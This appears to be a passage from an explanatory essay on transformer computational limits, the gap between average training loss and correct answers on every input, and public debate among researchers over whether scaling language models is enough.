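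One of the main reasons to believe the assumption is nevertheless gone. Before October, disproving it would also have disproved the strong hypothesis, which many researchers thought unlikely. Now the main evidence for it is that decades of work have not produced a faster algorithm. That evidence is weaker than it used to be, because researchers had also failed for decades to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM, and in the same month they found one that takes n^1.9992 steps.

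Theorists have started to look for new foundations for quadratic lower bounds. Chukhin proves, without assuming any unproven hypothesis, that constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need nearly M² gates for orthogonal vectors when the strings are somewhat longer than log M. The proof doesn't cover ordinary algorithms or circuits with majority gates. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a different hypothesis about satisfiability and uses split-and-list to derive quadratic lower bounds for comparing strings. That hypothesis is too new to have much evidence behind it.

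Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the ordinary hypothesis survive almost intact under an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990. Under the 1990 hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, so 2^(n^0.99) steps would be too few. The new algorithms are consistent with this. For example, the ordinary hypothesis ruled out finding a round trip through every point of a planar network in 2^(o(√n)) steps, and the 1990 one still rules out doing so in 2^(n^0.49).

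This replacement does not help with attention. Solving orthogonal vectors in M^1.9 steps would give a satisfiability algorithm that takes 2^(0.95n) steps, which the 1990 hypothesis allows. A small loss in the exponent hardly matters for an exponential-time problem, but it removes the difference between N² and N^1.9.

The other limits on transformers do not depend on these hypotheses, and the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 is separate from them. It has been proved that a single pass is in TC0, that a fixed window has finitely many possible contents, and that halting is undecidable. If someone found a much faster exact algorithm for attention, models would produce the same outputs with less computation. A given model would still decide the same problems, but a developer could use longer inputs and more written steps for the same amount of computation.

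## Low average loss and correct answers on every input

A scaling law describes average loss over text, while a theorem about what a model can decide covers every input, including those nobody will ever type. The same model can therefore have a falling loss curve and a proven limit on what it can decide. Some public arguments about whether scale is enough go wrong by treating one kind of result as the other.

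### An average and a maximum

Loss is an average over tokens from one source of text. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) instead defines deciding a problem by a program's largest error over all inputs. The error on an input is 0 if the program's answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the program decides the problem if the largest error is 0. One wrong answer raises the maximum to 1, however rare the input is, and the definition does not depend on the source of the text.

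Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, such as the parity of a long string just before it. A model that works out the answer gives the right token a probability of 1 and adds nothing to the loss there, while a model that guesses gives it 0.5 and adds 0.693 nats. Averaged over a million tokens, guessing raises the loss by about 0.0000007 nats.

OpenAI reports its losses to two or three decimal places, and 0.001 is about 1,400 times this difference. The random variation between training runs is larger still. The guessing model could even have the lower loss if it did 0.0007 nats better than the other model on slightly more than one ordinary token in a thousand.

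An evaluator who suspects the weakness can expose it with a short test that asks only the hard questions. A model that guesses has less than one chance in a million of getting 20 out of 20 right. But passing only shows that the model can answer questions of the lengths in the test.

A model's average loss limits how often it can be guessing. If the loss is δ nats above the floor, at most a share δ/0.693 of all tokens can be determined yes-or-no answers to which the model gives probability 0.5. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss was 0.16 above the floor, so the limit is 23% of tokens. To lower it to one token in a million, a model would have to come within 0.0000007 nats of the floor, which would take 10³⁰ times Chinchilla's compute if the refitted law is taken literally. A model may learn a rare computation long before that, but its average loss would not prove it.

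A program that decides a problem correctly on every input can still have a high loss. For example, a short program that computes the parity of any string contains no information about English, so it may predict ordinary text no better than an untrained model.

Low average loss guarantees correct answers on every input only when the loss reaches its floor. Suppose the text contains questions from some decision problem at every length, each with a probability above zero. A model that matches the true probabilities everywhere answers all of them correctly and so decides the problem. No program can do this for the halting problem, but a program can get arbitrarily close to the floor by storing a table of correct answers for all programs up to some length and giving yes and no equal probability for longer ones. This guessing raises the average loss by 0.693 nats times the share of tokens that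 answer questions about longer programs, and that share shrinks toward zero as the table grows.

### When a limit shows up in the loss

A limit on computation raises the loss noticeably if predicting the text often requires the missing computation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) measures such limits by the lowest average error that any model in a family can reach. Its example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. In "She opened the door with her key" and "He opened the door with his key", the two words before "her" and "his" are the same, "door with". If the two sentences are equally common, a trigram model can predict the right word there at most half the time.

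More training text can't fix this, because the word that matters is outside the model's context. A longer context can, but counting longer word sequences takes exponentially more data. The weakness of LSTMs on later tokens in the 2020 experiments may be another limit that shows up on ordinary text. Long parity questions are rare on the web, so a model's failure on them has no comparable effect on its average loss.

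Loss also averages over text that people wrote, so the model reads human text before every prediction, whereas in use it reads its own output. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses an earlier result to show that, in the worst case, a model with a small cross-entropy can still generate long passages that differ greatly from what people write. This is possible because small errors add up over a passage. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the model typically gives a real passage of that length a probability 22,000 times too low.

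### Text that is harder to predict than to write

To reach the loss floor, a model must predict the true probabilities, and working them out can take far more computation than writing the text did. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Someone can write the entry "3599, 59, 61" by multiplying 59 by 61, but a model has to factor 3599 to predict "59".

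Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can factor the product on existing computers. If the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines it, so the lowest possible loss on its digits is zero. A model that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over the possible primes. An even spread over the roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes of 300 digits gives a loss of 684 nats.

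Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hash values followed by the texts they came from. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A predictor that sees the text first only has to compute the hash, but one that sees the hash first has to recover the text. The total entropy is the same in both orders, so the two lists are equally predictable by Shannon's measure.

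Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a general result of this kind about pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But for a predictor that runs in polynomial time, the entropy is almost a million bits. Such generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Ordinary software produces random numbers this way. The JAX library, for example, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

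No fixed multiple of the computation used to write a text is always enough to predict it as well as possible. If a program wrote the text using coin flips, a predictor that knows the program could run it on every possible sequence of flips and get the exact probabilities by counting the runs that agree with the text so far. But a program that uses 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible runs, so there may be no feasible model that can reach the loss floor, even though a program could reach it in principle.

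People spend hours on passages that a model has to predict in one pass. Yudkowsky estimates that a pass in GPT-4 has about 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". Finzi and colleagues suggest that a fixed depth may similarly limit what a model can learn from data, compared with the variable depth that written steps allow. Text could then look random to a model that predicts it in one pass but regular to a model that works through it. The constant E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues may therefore be higher than the true floor. Fitting E estimates the loss that one family of models approaches, but it can't separate real randomness from structure that those models are unable to compute.

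Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters on his post objected that this compares a perfect score on one task with ordinary performance on another. People could also be better at predicting or at reaching their goals, so the human task also leaves room for performance above the human level. One commenter noted that practically every task is harder than being human in this sense, including chess and computing digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

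Training on human text keeps rewarding improvement even after a model is as able as the people who wrote it, so imitation need not cap models at human level. This doesn't show that any particular model will go further. Training rewards factoring large numbers, for example, but that doesn't help a model that has no feasible way to factor them.

### What "scale" can mean

The effect of scaling depends on what grows. The right-hand column of the table below shows what a model can do with suitable weights, if the conditions of the theorems on single passes, written steps and memory hold.

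| What grows | Effect on loss | Effect on what a model can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with the same number of layers | Falls slowly toward a floor | Longer inputs become manageable, but a single pass stays in TC0 |
| Training data and training compute | Falls slowly toward a floor | None by itself, but it affects which weights training finds |
| Layers | Falls about as much as when the same number of parameters goes into width | More steps in sequence per pass; can go beyond TC0 only if the number of layers grows with the input |
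| Written steps | None, as developers measure it | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, if the steps can grow as any power of the input length |
| Context window | Falls a little, by less and less | Every problem solvable in about as much memory as the window holds |
| Tools and outside memory | None for the base model | Anything an algorithm can decide, if the memory can grow |

Increasing parameters, data and training compute lowers the loss but hardly extends the set of problems a model decides. Written steps and tools extend that set but hardly lower the loss, which explains how o3 could be far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. None of the changes in the table makes the halting problem decidable. Because the loss and the set of problems a model decides can improve separately, anyone who claims that "scaling has stopped working" needs to specify which quantity they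 mean.

Suitable weights may exist even if training never finds them. Zhao therefore separates the questions of whether some function in a class is right on every input, whether some program is, and whether a learner can find such a program from data. Functions used in cryptography are easy to compute with the key, but a learner does not discover them from examples alone.

Tools can also supply information that computation cannot replace. Majumdar splits the gap between a task's reliability ceiling and perfect reliability into a part that more context can close and a part that depends on taste. In medical diagnosis, looking up a patient's test results closes some of the gap due to missing context, which a larger model without the results cannot do. Arithmetic already has a ceiling of 1, so a calculator can only help by doing the computation, although Majumdar counts calculators among the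 tools that raise the ceiling.

### Scale is enough, or nearly

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended much the same view since 2017. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, clever methods matter little compared with seven factors: raw compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and two ways of keeping the computation numerically stable.

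In 2019 Amodei thought there was about a 50% chance that this was right. By 2026 he gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". His main remaining doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. As evidence, he cites continued gains from pre-training and scores on many tasks that rise with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. The forecast goes well beyond this evidence, because it assumes that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over.

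Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for expecting general ability from next-token prediction. As Yudkowsky reports it, text is only a shadow of the processes that produced it, and learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki similarly expects new abilities to come mainly from lower loss, but he does not rely on size alone. He thinks AI systems could produce a great many new ideas for pre-training as early as 2027, much as they did for open problems in mathematics.

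In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that unexpected abilities emerge as error falls. They argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because the strong one leaves open which abilities will appear and when. Pachocki's claim about new abilities is a form of the strong hypothesis. Amodei's forecast at least has a date, though people may disagree about whether a given system counts as a "country of geniuses".

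### Scale works, but research has to do more

By late 2025 Sutskever had changed his emphasis. In Patel's November interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked pre-training because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

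Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student does well after only 100 hours, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

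This disagreement is about tasks. Sutskever accepts that pre-training reliably produces gains, and the faster fall of OpenAI's loss in 2026 does not show how well models generalise. In the interview with Patel, Amodei replies that broader training solves the problem. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and generalised poorly, and models began to generalise only when they trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects the same from reinforcement learning as companies add more kinds of tasks. He finds it puzzling that models need trillions of tokens when people do not, but guesses that this won't matter.

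### A dead end, or too little return

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now chairs AMI Labs, says that language models won't lead to human-level AI. In a lecture at Brown University, he argued that today's systems are helpless in the physical world because they cannot predict the results of their actions (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). At Davos in January 2026, he said that training on text alone would never be enough (Fortune, 2026). He repeated the argument in Paris in September and presented an alternative design called JEPA, which learns to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the next word or pixel (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

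In November 2026, IT之家's *仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported LeCun's calculation comparing a language model's training data with what a young child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. By this count, the child has received about as much data through sight alone as the model has from nearly all public text.

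The comparison counts raw bytes, though, and what the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next. Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from data, and use this measure to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. By that measure, a terabyte of visual data may be worth much less than a terabyte of text. LeCun may still be right that some knowledge of physics is missing from text. His claim is about data and tasks, and doesn't depend on which problems a transformer can decide.

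Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes an October study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero as showing that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Such a result is evidence against relying on parameters alone. It fits the finding that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability if they learned from different text, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what large models can learn from better data.

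The sceptics' strongest evidence in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* is how much experience machines need. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. The article also finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Critics and developers of language models can therefore agree on every published loss curve and still disagree about what further scaling will achieve.

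Sara Hooker, who runs Adaption Labs, told The Indian Express in February 2026 (*Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*) that scaling laws are "broken" and that "just making the model bigger is done". But she allows that pre-training may still bring some gains. She doubts that anyone will quadruple the size of a model within a year, and thinks that reinforcement learning and thinking time give more for less compute. This is mainly a claim about efficiency. Small exponents have always meant that each further gain takes more compute, so modest gains from extra parameters do not show that the law has broken.

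Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises an essay in which Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, which is consistent with the studies of task scores. One example is that Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. But Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as were used for Falcon, so the comparison is good evidence against scaling parameters alone but not against scaling data.

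Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants AI that combines neural networks with explicit rules and models of the world. His *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026) cites a disappointing model from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI "was not built right first time around". Neither case tests a scaling law, since a company can spend heavily and still choose poor data or methods.

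### Arguments that mix the two standards

Sceptics are mistaken when they treat a worst-case theorem as a claim about typical performance. The proofs that hallucination is inevitable show that errors must exist, not how often they occur. Zhao makes a related mistake by classing the halting problem among those where no data helps. This is true for a learner that can only run programs, because a program still running after a million steps looks the same whether it stops later or never. But Suzuki and colleagues proved that labelled examples do help on average.

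Language models produce their output by predicting the next token, but this does not limit what they can compute by writing out steps. Transformer calls the complaint that they only predict the next token a sceptic's trope.

Supporters of scaling make the opposite mistake when they treat a smooth loss curve as a guarantee of reliability. A bank or a hospital that needs a system to be right on rare cases learns almost nothing about those cases from the average loss. Yudkowsky's argument also does not support a forecast. Reaching the minimum possible loss may require superhuman computation, but a forecast depends on how far above that minimum real models remain, and on which tokens.

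A single success doesn't establish a model's average performance or show that it answers every input correctly. After Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed the months of guidance that Alpöge had given. The proof shows what one person and one model could do with one very hard problem. Measuring how often the model would succeed on others without that guidance requires testing it on a representative set of them and counting the failures.
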